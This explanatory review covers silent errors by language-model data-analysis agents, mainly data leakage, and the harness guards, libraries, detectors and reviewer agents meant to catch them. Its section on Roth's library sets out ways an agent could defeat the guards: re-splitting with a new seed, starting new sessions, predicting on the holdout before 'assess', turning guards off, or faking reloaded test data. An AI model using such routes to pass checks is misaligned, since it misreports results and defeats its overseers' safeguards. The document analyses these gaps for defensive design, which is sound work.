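# Enforced workflows, statistical guardrails and reviewer agents for automated data analysis

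## Silent errors in automated analysis and the points at which they can be stopped

An analysis agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a data analysis from question to report. A person provides files and a question. The agent plans the work, writes code, runs it on the data, reads the output and decides what to do next, repeating these steps until it writes up a result. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the defining feature because each step can depend on what the previous one found, so its definition excludes systems that answer once and stop.

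The software around a language model is called its harness. The harness determines what the model can see and do, in what order, and what gets checked. The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. One might let it read every file and run any code, while another might allow only a short list of approved operations and withhold part of the data. Most proposals for making automated analysis safer change the harness, not the model.

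### An analysis that runs cleanly and is wrong

A hypothetical hospital has a table of 40 past patients. Each row gives a patient's pulse on arrival, length of stay in days, and whether they needed intensive care. A manager asks an agent to predict, as accurately as possible, which patients will need intensive care. The hospital wants the prediction when a patient arrives, so that it can hold a bed, but the manager forgets to mention this.

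The agent opens the table and finds two blank pulse readings, which it fills with the average pulse. Cleaning and reshaping data like this before modelling is called preprocessing. The agent then divides the patients into three groups. The model learns from 24 of them, the training data. Another 8 are the validation data, which the agent uses to compare candidate models. The last 8 are the holdout, which the agent sets aside before modelling and uses only to measure the final model. The holdout is needed because the candidate that did best on the validation data probably did so partly by luck, so its validation score overstates how well it performs.

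Suppose there are two candidates, one that ranks patients by pulse and one that ranks them by days in hospital. The second does better on the validation data, so the agent picks it and turns to the holdout:

| Patient | Pulse on arrival | Days in hospital | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 | 14 | yes |
| B | 96 | 11 | yes |
| C | 84 | 9 | yes |
| D | 104 | 10 | no |
| E | 92 | 4 | no |
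| F | 88 | 3 | no |
| G | 76 | 2 | no |
| H | 72 | 2 | no |

A common score for such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), which Google describes to developers as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Of the eight patients, three went to intensive care and five did not, which makes 15 pairs of one patient from each group. Ranking by days in hospital puts the intensive-care patient higher in 14 of the 15 pairs, an AUC of 0.93. Ranking by pulse does so in 11, an AUC of 0.73, and guessing would average 0.5. The agent reports 0.93, with correct arithmetic and no error message.

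The model is also useless, because nobody knows on arrival how long a patient will stay, and a long stay is partly a consequence of intensive care. This is data leakage, in which information that would not be available when the model is used influences the model or a choice made during the analysis, making the measured performance too good. The holdout does not protect against this because it contains the same length-of-stay column.

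A second, smaller leak occurs if the agent computed the average pulse from all 40 patients, because the holdout data then affected how the training data was prepared. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, advises splitting the data first and computing every such average from the training part alone. Its example tries to predict random binary labels from 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns. Picking the 25 most promising columns before the split gives an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.5 when they are picked after the split.

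*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows agents making the hospital mistake. The agents chose the inputs for a model of hospital deaths from artificial records that included columns filled in only after admission. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose such columns in all 10 runs when told to maximise AUC with no mention of timing, but in none of 10 when told to predict at admission. A chat run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 avoided them under both instructions. At least some of the problem therefore comes from requests that don't say when the prediction is to be made, which a capable model may or may not work out for itself.

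Many analyses test whether two things are related rather than make predictions. They usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as these if there were no relationship. Researchers often declare an effect when the p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, a valid test with that threshold wrongly declares one, a Type I error, at most 5% of the time. That guarantee depends on the test's assumptions, but code will run whether or not they hold. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer genetics, an analysis of whether tumours with more mutations also differ in purity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a significant association that those points had produced. A test that uses only the rank order of the values finds no significant association.

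### Silent errors and their neighbours

A silent error is a mistake that leaves the code running and the output plausible, so nothing signals failure. The hospital model and the cancer result are both examples. Such errors are common among failures. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 405 of one agent's 580 failed runs as silent errors.

*CausalVerify* (2026) tested seven language models on 100 problems each, asking them to estimate the effect of one thing on another. In 274 of the 700 attempts, the failure was easy to see because the model produced no code or the code failed. Of the 426 analyses that ran, 66 (15.5%) were wrong. The share of silent errors is slightly lower, because in 15 of those 66 the model never reported the effect it was supposed to estimate, and a reader would presumably notice a missing answer. The error rate also varied considerably between models.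 Once their code ran, the Claude and Gemini models in the test were right at least 93% of the time, against 79.5% for the older GPT-4o.

A fault does more damage when it is silent. *RITE* (2026) tested ten models as shopping agents whose software tools sometimes failed. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.83 with working tools, 0.51 to 0.56 when a tool failed and returned an error message, and 0.28 to 0.40 when the corresponding failure came without any signal. The test covered shopping rather than statistics, but it supports an idea behind many of the remedies, that an error message is useful even if nothing repairs the fault automatically, because the agent can then try something else.

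An agent can also report a figure that no code produced. Yan and colleagues count fabricated data among silent errors, but it is useful to treat invented figures separately because searching the log of what the code printed will expose them. The same search would not catch the hospital's 0.93, which the code did print.

It is hardest to distinguish an error from a defensible choice that other analysts would make differently. One analyst might fill in missing pulse readings with the mean and another with the median, and both could justify their choice. Zhou and colleagues note that a data question rarely has a single canonical solution. A workable test is whether a competent analyst who knew the purpose of the work could defend the step. Nobody could defend using the number of days a patient spent in hospital to make a prediction on arrival, because that number isn't known yet. Benchmarks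 mostly score an agent against one reference answer, so they can't always apply this test, and some of what they count as error may be legitimate disagreement.

Running the analysis again doesn't help much either. In a study of agents that fix software bugs, *Confident and Wrong (2026)* found that one model's wrong fixes were nearly identical across repeated attempts at the same task. The agent had misread the problem in the same way each time, so agreement between runs was not evidence that it was right.

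### Where an error can be stopped

The earliest point to stop a silent error is before the agent writes any code. The harness builder can make an error impossible, for instance by keeping the holdout rows in a store that only the final scoring function can open, or by deleting the days-in-hospital column from the table the agent receives. This is the strongest protection available, but it requires the most foresight, because someone has to know in advance that the operation is wrong for every analysis the agent will do. Deleting the days-in-hospital column, for example, protects a prediction made on arrival but removes data necessary for a study of costs.

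An error can next be stopped when the agent submits an operation. A guard is a fixed rule in code that rejects an operation that breaks a stated condition, usually with a message explaining why. It works only if code can check the condition. For example, code can't apply the rule "Use nothing recorded after the moment of prediction" until somebody has labelled each column with the time its value becomes known. Shortcuts such as matching column names are fragile. When Bao and colleagues screened columns against a list of forbidden names, the screen caught the leak in all 10 runs with the original names, but in none of 10 after they renamed the columns. A check that traced each column back to its source caught the leak in all 10 runs under either naming. However, this check accepts whatever source the agent declares, so a false declaration gets past it.

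A guard also needs enough information about the data to identify an error. Suppose an agent filters a table for the country "United States" when the column spells it "USA". The system that Yan and colleagues built rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the values in that column. If it has just a preview of the first rows, it allows the filter, because "United States" might appear further down.

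Other tests run after a stage of the work has finished. A gate is a point between two stages that the analysis passes only if its output meets set tests. For example, after the agent joins the patient table to a table of blood results, a gate can check that there are still 40 patients and that every pulse is humanly possible. Someone must decide beforehand what good output looks like, which is easy enough for row counts but much harder for findings. A gate that stopped every AUC above 0.95 as too good to be true would let the hospital's 0.93 through, and it would block a sound model of an easy problem.

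Once the work is complete, a reviewer agent, a second language-model agent separate from the analyst, can inspect it and report or correct faults. Nobody has to foresee the fault. A reviewer might flag "days in hospital" as an input that may not be available when the prediction is made, without any rule telling it to. This takes judgement and enough material to apply it to. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* describes four published papers on predicting civil wars whose main findings were invalid because of leakage. Reading the papers could not have revealed any of these errors, so a reviewer needs the code as well as the report, and preferably the data and the original question too. The analyst and reviewer may also miss the same faults. *Confident and Wrong* found heavy overlap between the bug-fixing tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 failed silently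 and those on which Meta's Llama 4 did, so using a different company's model as reviewer may provide less independence than one would hope.

The remaining option is sign-off, where the agent stops until a person approves a stated analytic decision. People know things that are not in any file, such as what the hospital wants the prediction for. But they need time and a decision presented in a form they can judge. A busy manager asked to approve "model 2, AUC 0.93" will probably say yes, but will immediately answer no when asked whether anyone will know the length of stay when the patient arrives.

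Sign-off comes last in this ordering because a person's time is the scarcest resource, but the question can be asked at the start, and asking it may take little effort. Adding one sentence about timing took GPT-6 Astra from ten leaks to none. Models can still ignore such an instruction, though. Bao and colleagues had tested two older models a month earlier, in August 2026. After being told to predict at admission, DeepSeek V3 used the leaking columns in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. Neither leaked in ten runs when a program checked the choice of columns and sent it back for revision.

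*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, October 2025) examined 45 systems and concluded that over 90% lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms. Elsewhere in the survey, the same percentage refers to security, privacy and compliance, which have little to do with whether a p-value is valid. The survey's table has "None" under trust and safety for only 24 systems, and lists unit tests (small automatic checks on code), validation steps or a human in the loop for others. A fairer reading is that about half had no safeguards listed and the rest had partial ones. The survey is also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

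### Two questions for every remedy

Any remedy should be judged by both how many errors it removes and how many valid analyses it blocks. The number of errors removed is a poor test on its own, because a harness that blocked every analysis would remove them all. Blocking a valid analysis is a false rejection, and guards, gates and reviewers can all cause one.

The share of a guard's alarms that are false depends on how often the agent makes errors. In a hypothetical set of 200 analyses, 30 are silently wrong, close to the rate in *CausalVerify*. A guard that catches 80% of the wrong analyses and mistakenly blocks 10% of the valid ones stops 24 wrong analyses and 17 valid ones, so about two in five of its alarms are false. If the agent improves until only 10 of the 200 are wrong, the same guard stops 8 wrong analyses and 19 valid ones, so most of its alarms are false. A check that is useful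 with a weak agent can therefore become a nuisance with a strong one.

Published evaluations report the first number far more often than the second. Bao and colleagues, a partial exception, tested their leakage check on 90 labelled cases and found no missed leaks or false alarms. They then deliberately corrupted the check, and where it raised false alarms, the agent acted on them and discarded good columns.

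## Libraries that refuse to run a leaking workflow

Suppose the hospital's agent writes a line of code that trains its model on all 40 patients, including the holdout. Prevention means the line fails with an error before training, so the misleading score never exists. Detection means the line runs, and a separate tool examines the code and flags the leak to its user. Most popular libraries offer neither for this kind of mistake. They have a safe default, a recommended way of working that avoids the leak, but the leaking line still runs.

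Prevention suits agents well because they can act on an error message immediately, whereas a detector helps only if the harness runs it and passes the result to the agent.

### What scikit-learn and tidymodels enforce

In scikit-learn, a model or preprocessing step learns from data through a function called `fit`, and the library raises an error if an agent tries to make predictions with a model before fitting it. The library also offers pipelines, which bundle the preprocessing steps with the model. When an agent fits a pipeline to the 24 training patients, the pipeline computes the average pulse from those 24 and uses it to fill blanks in the holdout. In cross-validation, which cuts the training data into parts called folds and uses each in turn as validation data, the pipeline computes the average from the remaining folds each time. A pipeline therefore prevents the leak that comes from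 averaging over all 40 patients.

Pipelines are optional, though, and they accept any rows. The function that splits the data returns plain arrays with no record of which one is the holdout, so code can train on the holdout, or score fifty models on it, without raising an error.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning et al., 2022) examined 107,603 public notebooks, documents that mix code with its output. Only 5.5% used pipelines, and the researchers' detector still reported preprocessing leaks in 18.1% of those. The rate was 12.3% for all notebooks and 32.9% for notebooks that rescale their data, so it's unclear from these figures whether pipelines helped. In the samples the researchers inspected, people often left part of the preprocessing outside the pipeline.

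The tidymodels packages, written for the statistical language R, go a little further. A "recipe" holds the preprocessing steps, a "workflow" ties the recipe to a model, and the software then repeats the preprocessing separately for each fold. The function `last_fit()` trains the chosen model and scores it on the holdout. Judging by its name, it is meant to be run once. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, calls tidymodels the existing framework that comes closest to preventing leakage, but points out that a user can change the model and score it on the holdout again without getting an error. Roth wrote a competing library, so the comparison is not neutral.

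These defaults also protect mainly against a leak that usually does little harm. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), Roth's companion study, found that rescaling the data before the split inflated results far less than choosing models on holdout scores, which a pipeline does not prevent.

### Tools that flag leaks in existing code

Early tools looked for leaks by running the code, usually after a result looked suspicious. Static analysis can find a leak earlier because it examines code without running it. In *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data Science Code*, Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022) described what they believed was the first static tool for data leakage. They reported that it took about 41 milliseconds per notebook on average, but not how often it was right.

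Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their analyser, which follows each table through the code and separates steps that handle rows one at a time from steps that combine rows. Filling blanks with a fixed number handles each row alone, so it can't carry information between rows, but computing an average combines them. If an average computed using test data reaches the training data, the analyser reports preprocessing leakage. It reports overlap leakage when training and test data share rows, and multi-test leakage when code scores models repeatedly on the same data and no unused test data remains.

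The researchers labelled 100 notebooks by hand, and the analyser could process 94 of them. It raised 41 alarms, of which 40 were correct (a precision of 97.6%), but it missed 19 of the 59 real leaks (a recall of 67.8%). The paper's headline accuracy of 92.9% is less informative because it counts three verdicts per notebook, 282 in total, and in most of these there was no leak to find. A tool that never raised an alarm would have scored 79%. The researchers had to correct their own labels for seven notebooks after comparing them with the analyser's output. In the wider collection, an average of 293 lines of code separated the source of a preprocessing leak from the point where the model used the data.

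In *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* (2024), Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban tried to prove that a program has no leak. They define a program as leak-free if changing one row of the original data can alter the training data or the test data, but never both. For example, a program might rescale the values 3, 9, 9 and 9 so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then use the first two for training and the last two for testing. The rescaled values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the first value is changed to 9, all four values are equal and become 0, so changing one training row has altered both the training data and the test data. If the program instead splits the data first and rescales each half separately, the test values are 0 and 0 in both cases.

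The tool uses an approximation because trying every possible change is impossible. For each table, it records the source file, the range of rows, and whether a step such as rescaling has mixed information between rows. Training and test data pass if their rows don't overlap and, when both come from the same file, neither has been through such a step.

The tool raised 27 alarms on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and 25 were correct, a precision of 93%. In the 2025 journal version, *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković trace both false alarms to scikit-learn functions that share a name, only some of which mix rows. They don't report how many leaks the tool missed, and the number may be large. The tool found preprocessing leaks in only 5 of the 2,111 notebooks, whereas Yang and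 colleagues' analyser reported them in more than half of the notebooks from two Kaggle competitions. The competitions and the rules for what counts as a leak differ, but the gap is very wide.

Two later tools made Yang and colleagues' analyser easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) built it into PyCharm, a program for writing Python, and added suggested repairs. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to notebooks and let users have a language model make the repair. Neither team measured accuracy again. Eight volunteers tried the first tool and three tried the second, and most were satisfied.

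The repairs are often incomplete. If code has scored several models on one holdout, the 2025 update inserts a call to `load_test_data()`, a function that the user still has to write. A hospital with no further patients has no new data for the function to load, and an agent told to clear the warning might make it return the old data. Yang and colleagues warn that saving data to a file and loading it again can defeat their analyser.

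*foldguard*, a Python package first released in August 2026, checks for leakage while the code runs. The user marks the holdout, and the package carries that mark through later calculations. Code may compute a score from the holdout but may not use the score to choose anything, such as which model to keep. The package either records violations or stops the program at the first one.

The developer tested the package on 30 public pipelines, 23 of which had a leak. It flagged the leak in 15 of them, and in 20 after the developer rewrote the code in forms the package can follow. It also raised 10 false alarms on the 7 clean pipelines, all inside custom scoring functions. These would have wrongly stopped the program if the package had been set to do so. The developer has since exempted the most common cause of these alarms.

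### Roth's eight operations and four rules

All these tools have to cope with whatever code somebody writes. Roth's approach is to offer a small set of operations and check every call to them. Roth calls this a grammar, meaning a set of building blocks with rules about how they may combine, and has published working versions in Python and R. There are eight operations:

| Operation | What it does | Data it accepts |
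|---|---|---|
| `split` | Divides a table into training, validation and test data | Any table |
| `cv` | Sets up folds for cross-validation | Training data, alone or combined with validation data |
| `prepare` | Fills blanks, rescales numbers and encodes categories | Training or validation data |
| `fit` | Trains a model | Training or validation data, or the output of `cv` or `prepare` |
| `predict` | Applies a model to rows | Any table |
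| `evaluate` | Scores a model, as often as the user likes | Training or validation data |
| `explain` | Shows which inputs influence a model | Any table, or none |
| `assess` | Gives a model its final score | Test data that nobody has assessed before |

The test data here is the holdout. To enforce the last column, the library must identify which part of the data it has been given. When `split` runs, it computes a content hash of each part (a short fingerprint derived from its values) and stores it in a registry with a tag such as "train" or "test". When `fit` later receives a table, it recomputes the fingerprint and looks it up. If the tag is "test", or there is no entry, the call fails before training starts. Earlier versions attached the tag to the table itself, but routine operations such as merging two tables could silently delete it.

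Roth reduces the checks to four hard constraints:

1. `assess` works once per holdout, whichever model it receives.
2. Preparation comes after the split, and happens separately for each fold.
3. Each operation accepts only suitable inputs, so code can't train on test data or evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet.
4. `fit` rejects data that didn't come from `split`.

What an agent can do next therefore depends on what it has already done:

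| State | Calls that work | Calls that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged (a table straight from a file) | `split` | The other seven |
| Partitioned (after `split`) | `cv`, `prepare`, `fit` | `evaluate`, `explain`, `predict`, `assess` |
| Fitted (after `fit`) | `evaluate`, `explain`, `predict`, `assess` | `evaluate` on test data |
| Assessed (after `assess`) | `evaluate`, `explain`, `predict` | `assess` on the same holdout |

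The distinction between `evaluate` and `assess` is the most original part. In scikit-learn, users call the same scoring function on validation data and the holdout, so only their intention separates a trial score from a final one. Roth compares `evaluate` to homework, which students learn from, and `assess` to an exam. The two also return different kinds of object, so a program can check whether a result is a trial score or a final one.

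The library counts how often the user calls `evaluate` to score models on the validation data, but does not limit the number of calls. An agent can try 500 settings and keep the one with the best validation score. That score will be too optimistic, but the agent can still test the chosen setting fairly on the holdout.

### Choosing a model with and without the guards

Roth's paper gives two short programs that each choose between logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One uses scikit-learn and makes the choice on holdout scores. The other uses Roth's library:

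| Step | scikit-learn program | Program in Roth's library |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the data | `train_test_split` returns training and test arrays | `ml.split` returns and registers training, validation and test data |
| Train both models | `fit` on the training array | `ml.fit` on the training data |
| Compare them | AUC of each on the test array | `ml.evaluate` for each on the validation data |
| Retrain the winner | No such step | `ml.fit` on training and validation data combined |
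| Report a result | The higher of the two test scores | `ml.assess` on the test data, once |

Suppose both models have a true AUC of 0.75 but by chance score 0.72 and 0.79 on the test data. The first program reports 0.79, which is too high because it used the same data to choose the model and to score it. The second program might get the same two scores on its validation data and choose the same model, but it then scores that model on data it didn't use for the choice. This final score may be above or below 0.75, but it isn't biased upward.

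If an agent brings the scikit-learn habit to Roth's library, calling `ml.evaluate` on the test data fails. Calling `ml.assess` works for the first model but raises a `PartitionError` for the second, so the agent has no second holdout score to compare with the first. The same rule would also stop someone from comparing a finished model with a fixed baseline on one holdout, which is valid if neither changes afterwards.

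An agent can still get around the guards, because `predict` accepts any data, including the test data, and any number of calls. The agent can run `predict` with both models on the holdout, compute each AUC with scikit-learn, and then call `assess` on the model with the higher AUC. Every guard passes, and the final score has the same bias as in the first program. Roth warns in general terms that code outside the eight operations can leak, but does not include this route among the paper's five known gaps. An agent could take this route by accident, for example because it needs a measure that the library doesn't offer.

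### Gaps in the guarantee

Roth limits the guarantee to programs that use only the eight operations, run in one session, call `split` once, and create no new columns by hand before the split.

The last condition excludes a lot of ordinary work. The earlier example with random numbers picked the most promising columns before splitting. The paper says its guards reject workflows that select columns before the split, but it also says that a column derived from the outcome gets through if it was created before the split, because `split` accepts any table. Likewise, an agent could save the chosen columns as a new table and pass that to `split`. The library would register the result as clean, and `fit` would accept it.

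An agent can also get a fresh holdout within the same session by calling `split` again with a different random seed. This puts different patients in the test data, with new fingerprints, so `assess` works again. A new session starts with an empty registry, which makes the original holdout available again too. A harness that starts a new Python process for every command would therefore reset the limit each time, and an agent could keep retrying until it got a good score. The harness builder could prevent this by making the split once and keeping the holdout where the agent can't read it.

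A column that reveals the outcome is harder to catch. In the hospital example, the agent could follow every rule while using days in hospital as an input, and `assess` would return 0.93 as an official final result. Fingerprints can show where rows came from, but not when the hospital would have known the values in them. AlOmar and colleagues describe a similar case, a model that predicts yearly salary from data that includes monthly salary. *bioLeak* (2026), an R package for finding leaks, demonstrates the problem with an analysis whose folds are correct but whose data include a column computed from each subject's own outcomes. All five folds run without a failure, but the score is too high.

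The guarantee seems too strong even within its stated limits. If the hospital's table has several visits per patient, a plain `split` can put one patient's visits in both the training and test data. Roth counts such mismatched splits among the four classes of leakage that the guarantee covers. The library has `split_group` to keep a patient's visits together and `split_temporal` to keep later records out of the training data, but the agent has to choose the right one. The paper also lists ordinary cross-validation on time-ordered data as poor practice that the grammar allows.

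Finally, the setting `config(guards="off")` disables every guard, and an agent that can import scikit-learn can bypass Roth's library. If the harness lets the agent run any Python, the library is therefore only a safe default and can't guarantee that leaks are prevented.

### Evidence that the guards reduce errors

Roth leaves open whether the guards reduce leakage in practice and proposes an experiment to test this. One group of students would write code with Roth's library and another with scikit-learn, and an automatic checker would count the leaks without information about which library each student used. With 25 students in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Roth accepts that the experiment might find no difference, and also predicts that the guards will work as well on code from language models as on code from people.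 No such experiment appears to have been published, with either people or models.

The nearest evidence for agents is the small hospital test by Bao and colleagues, in which two older models stopped using leaking columns once a program sent bad choices back to them. That suggests agents can respond well to a rejection, though the test used a different kind of check. An agent that gets a `PartitionError` might go back to its validation data, as Roth intends, or it might call `split` again with a new seed, a shortcut with no equivalent in the hospital test. Both responses clear the error, so an experiment would have to look for leaks in the whole program, not just count the calls the library rejected.

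## How much each kind of leakage inflates a result

Every rule in a library like Roth's can interrupt an agent or make it rewrite working code. Whether a rule is worth that disruption depends on how often agents make the mistake it blocks and how much that mistake changes the result. Researchers have measured the size of the change by leaking information on purpose and comparing the score with that of a clean analysis.

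### Measurements on ordinary tables

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* covers 2,047 public datasets, each a table with a yes-or-no outcome. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 input columns. For each dataset, Roth ran a clean analysis and a leaky one with the same folds and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so only the leak differed. The inflation is the leaky AUC minus the clean one. An inflation of 0.04 means the model appears to rank four more pairs in every hundred correctly. Roth treats anything below 0.003 as possible noise, because changing the seed alone can move a random forest's AUC by about that much.

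Rescaling columns before the split changed the average AUC by 0.000. Converting categories to numbers or grouping values into bins changed it by less than 0.001. Roth gives 0.005 as the upper limit for steps of this kind, which is slightly too low, because a chain of three such steps lowered the AUC by 0.007, making the model look worse.

Choosing a model by its test score had a much larger effect. Roth scored ten model settings on the test data and reported the best score, which was on average 0.040 higher than the clean score. But the clean analysis used a setting picked at random, so part of the 0.040 comes from choosing a better model rather than from leakage. Choosing the clean analysis's setting on validation data would have made the comparison fairer.

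An agent can also train one model with several seeds and report the best score. These models should all be about equally good, so Roth treats any gain as luck. The table shows how the inflation changed with the number of rows:

| Rows | Reporting the best of ten seeds | Choosing a model on test data | Rescaling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
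| 2,000 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.000 |

Roth concludes that the seed effect vanishes by 5,000 rows, and that most of what remains in the model-choice column is a real difference between models. The seed effect does become small, but the sudden drop is suspicious. Roth also says this effect should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so 0.059 at 2,000 rows should fall only to about 0.037 at 5,000. The two largest sizes also use a different set of datasets, 152 instead of 239, which may explain some of the drop. Building 5,000 rows into a guard as a safe limit would therefore be unwise.

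The paper also gives two figures for the best of ten seeds across the whole collection, 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another. If the lower figure is right, luck explains less than half of the 0.040 inflation from choosing models on the test data. Choosing on the test data clearly inflates results more than rescaling too early, but how much more is uncertain.

Ordinary cross-validation mixes early and late rows, so a model can train on rows later than the ones it is tested on. In a smaller experiment on 14 datasets with real dates, this raised the AUC by 0.023 on average compared with training on earlier rows and testing on later ones. The AUC rose on only 8 of the 14, so the average depends on a few datasets.

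Using the outcomes to choose columns before the split inflated the result by only 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer columns than rows. It inflated the result by 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, and by up to 0.10 where there were about as many columns as rows. These figures don't match the paper on the library, where Roth says the rule against unregistered data prevents an inflation of 0.040 and describes the error as choosing columns with test labels. But the 0.040 comes from the experiment on choosing models.

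### A second benchmark

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) tested five leaks on eight datasets, six public and two artificial, with between 150 and 6,366 rows. Testing each leak on each dataset with three types of model and five random splits produced 600 pairs of clean and leaky scores. Because scores from the same dataset aren't independent, Sharma averaged them within each dataset and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the eight averages.

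| Leak | *Which Leakage Types Matter?* | Sharma (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with all rows | 0.000 | −0.0001 (−0.0006 to 0.0003) |
| Filling blanks with the median of all rows | No separate figure | −0.001 (−0.003 to 0.0002) |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome | 0.021 | 0.024 (0.006 to 0.049) |
| Choosing columns by outcome | 0.001 to 0.018 | 0.019 (0.006 to 0.034) |
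| Copying test rows into the training data | 0.013 to 0.026 in flexible models | 0.015 (0.004 to 0.028) |
| Choosing among ten models on test data | 0.040 | Not tested |

The studies agree that rescaling hardly matters on tables like these, but that leaks involving outcomes or copied rows matter. The close match between some of the figures is partly coincidence. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random numbers to each dataset to test leakage from choosing columns, and a meaningless category to test leakage from average outcomes, so different choices would have given different figures. Four of the eight datasets also had an AUC above 0.98 without leakage, so a leak could barely raise it.

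The amount of inflation also depends on the type of model. Copied rows raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 but that of logistic regression by only 0.007, presumably because a forest can memorise individual rows. Choosing columns using all the data inflated logistic regression more, raising its AUC by about 0.025, compared with 0.007 for forests.

Neither study tested the hospital's main mistake, using an input recorded after the time of prediction. In that invented example, the input raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.93, a much larger increase than any average in the table.

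### Why choosing columns does more harm than rescaling them

Choosing columns before the split lifted accuracy on random data to 0.76 in scikit-learn's example, and the effect can be far stronger. Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of course notes, teaches this with an adaptation of a well-known textbook simulation. The textbook version has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 columns of random numbers. Since the columns have nothing to do with the classes, any model will be wrong about 50% of the time on new samples. The analysis goes as follows:

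1. Calculate how strongly each column correlates with the class across all 50 samples, and keep the 100 columns with the highest correlations.
2. Divide the samples into folds.
3. For each fold, predict each sample's class by copying the class of the most similar sample in the other folds.

Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

With 50 samples, a random column's correlation with the class is typically within about 0.14 of zero, but the best 100 out of 5,000 will reach about 0.3 or more by chance. Step 1 computed these correlations on all 50 samples, including the ones that later served as test data. As a result, in a random set of ten samples, the chosen columns still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the class, when it should have been zero. Each column predicts the class only weakly, but 100 of them together identify it almost every time. If the analyst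 chooses the columns again for each fold, using only the other folds, the estimated error returns to about 50%.

A harness can check for this leak by shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the whole analysis. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, lists above-chance accuracy on random labels as a warning sign. The test would miss the leak from the hospital's length-of-stay column, because shuffling also breaks the link between that column and the outcome.

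Rescaling can happen just as early without this effect. Suppose the hospital's agent subtracts the average pulse of all 40 patients from every reading. If the average is about 90, including a holdout patient with a pulse of 118 changes it by less than one beat. This shifts every reading by the same amount, so the patients stay in the same order, and it carries no information about who went to intensive care. Choosing columns, by contrast, uses the outcomes directly and searches thousands of candidates, so it can pick columns that match the outcomes only by chance.

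Even a simple average is harmful when it averages outcomes. An agent might replace each patient's postcode with the share of patients from that postcode who needed intensive care. If a postcode has only two patients, each patient's own outcome makes up half of that number, so the model's input partly contains the answer. Sharma tested this with meaningless categories and logistic regression, and found inflation of 0.059 with about two rows per category, 0.029 with five and 0.006 with fifty.

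A step that ignores the outcomes can still bias the score. The same textbook says that an analyst may keep the columns with the highest variance before cross-validation, because this ignores the class labels. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) showed that this can distort the score badly when there are many columns and few rows. A column is more likely to be kept if a validation row has an extreme value in that column, and a linear model tends to make its largest errors on extreme values. The validation rows are therefore harder to predict than new rows would be.

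In one simulation by Moscovich and Rosset, with 100 columns and 20 to 25 training rows, the model did worse than always predicting zero on the validation data, but better than that baseline on new data. An agent that trusted the validation score would have discarded a useful model. For a simplified case, Moscovich and Rosset proved that the bias in the validation score disappears as rows are added, and grows in proportion to the number of columns when the number of rows is fixed. In another example, where rare categories were grouped before the split, the direction of the bias depended on how noisy the data were. There is no standard amount an analyst could subtract to correct for the bias.

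### Brain scans, repeated measurements and time series

Brain-imaging studies often have far more columns than people. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, tried to predict age, reasoning scores and attention problems from the connections between 268 brain regions. That makes 35,778 possible connections per person. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values, so their figures aren't comparable with AUC. In one dataset of roughly 400 to 600 people, the leaks had these effects:

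| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the clean analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change from choosing connections using everyone | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change from duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change from separating family members in the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change from adjusting for background variables using everyone | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

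Leakage inflated results most where the true signal was weakest. The clean analysis couldn't predict attention problems at all, but the leaky choice of connections produced a correlation of 0.48, which many researchers would publish. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a similar problem in a prominent paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. The paper's model had no predictive power once other researchers removed this leak. The paper had 254 citations, and the journal has since retracted it.

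The last row of the table shows a preprocessing mistake that made the results worse. An agent that made this mistake would understate a real relationship, and nobody would suspect leakage, because the score wouldn't look implausibly high.

The average effect of leakage also poorly predicts its effect in a single small study. When the researchers drew samples of 100 people from their largest dataset, separating family members changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. These changes mostly cancel out over many samples, but an agent usually has only one dataset.

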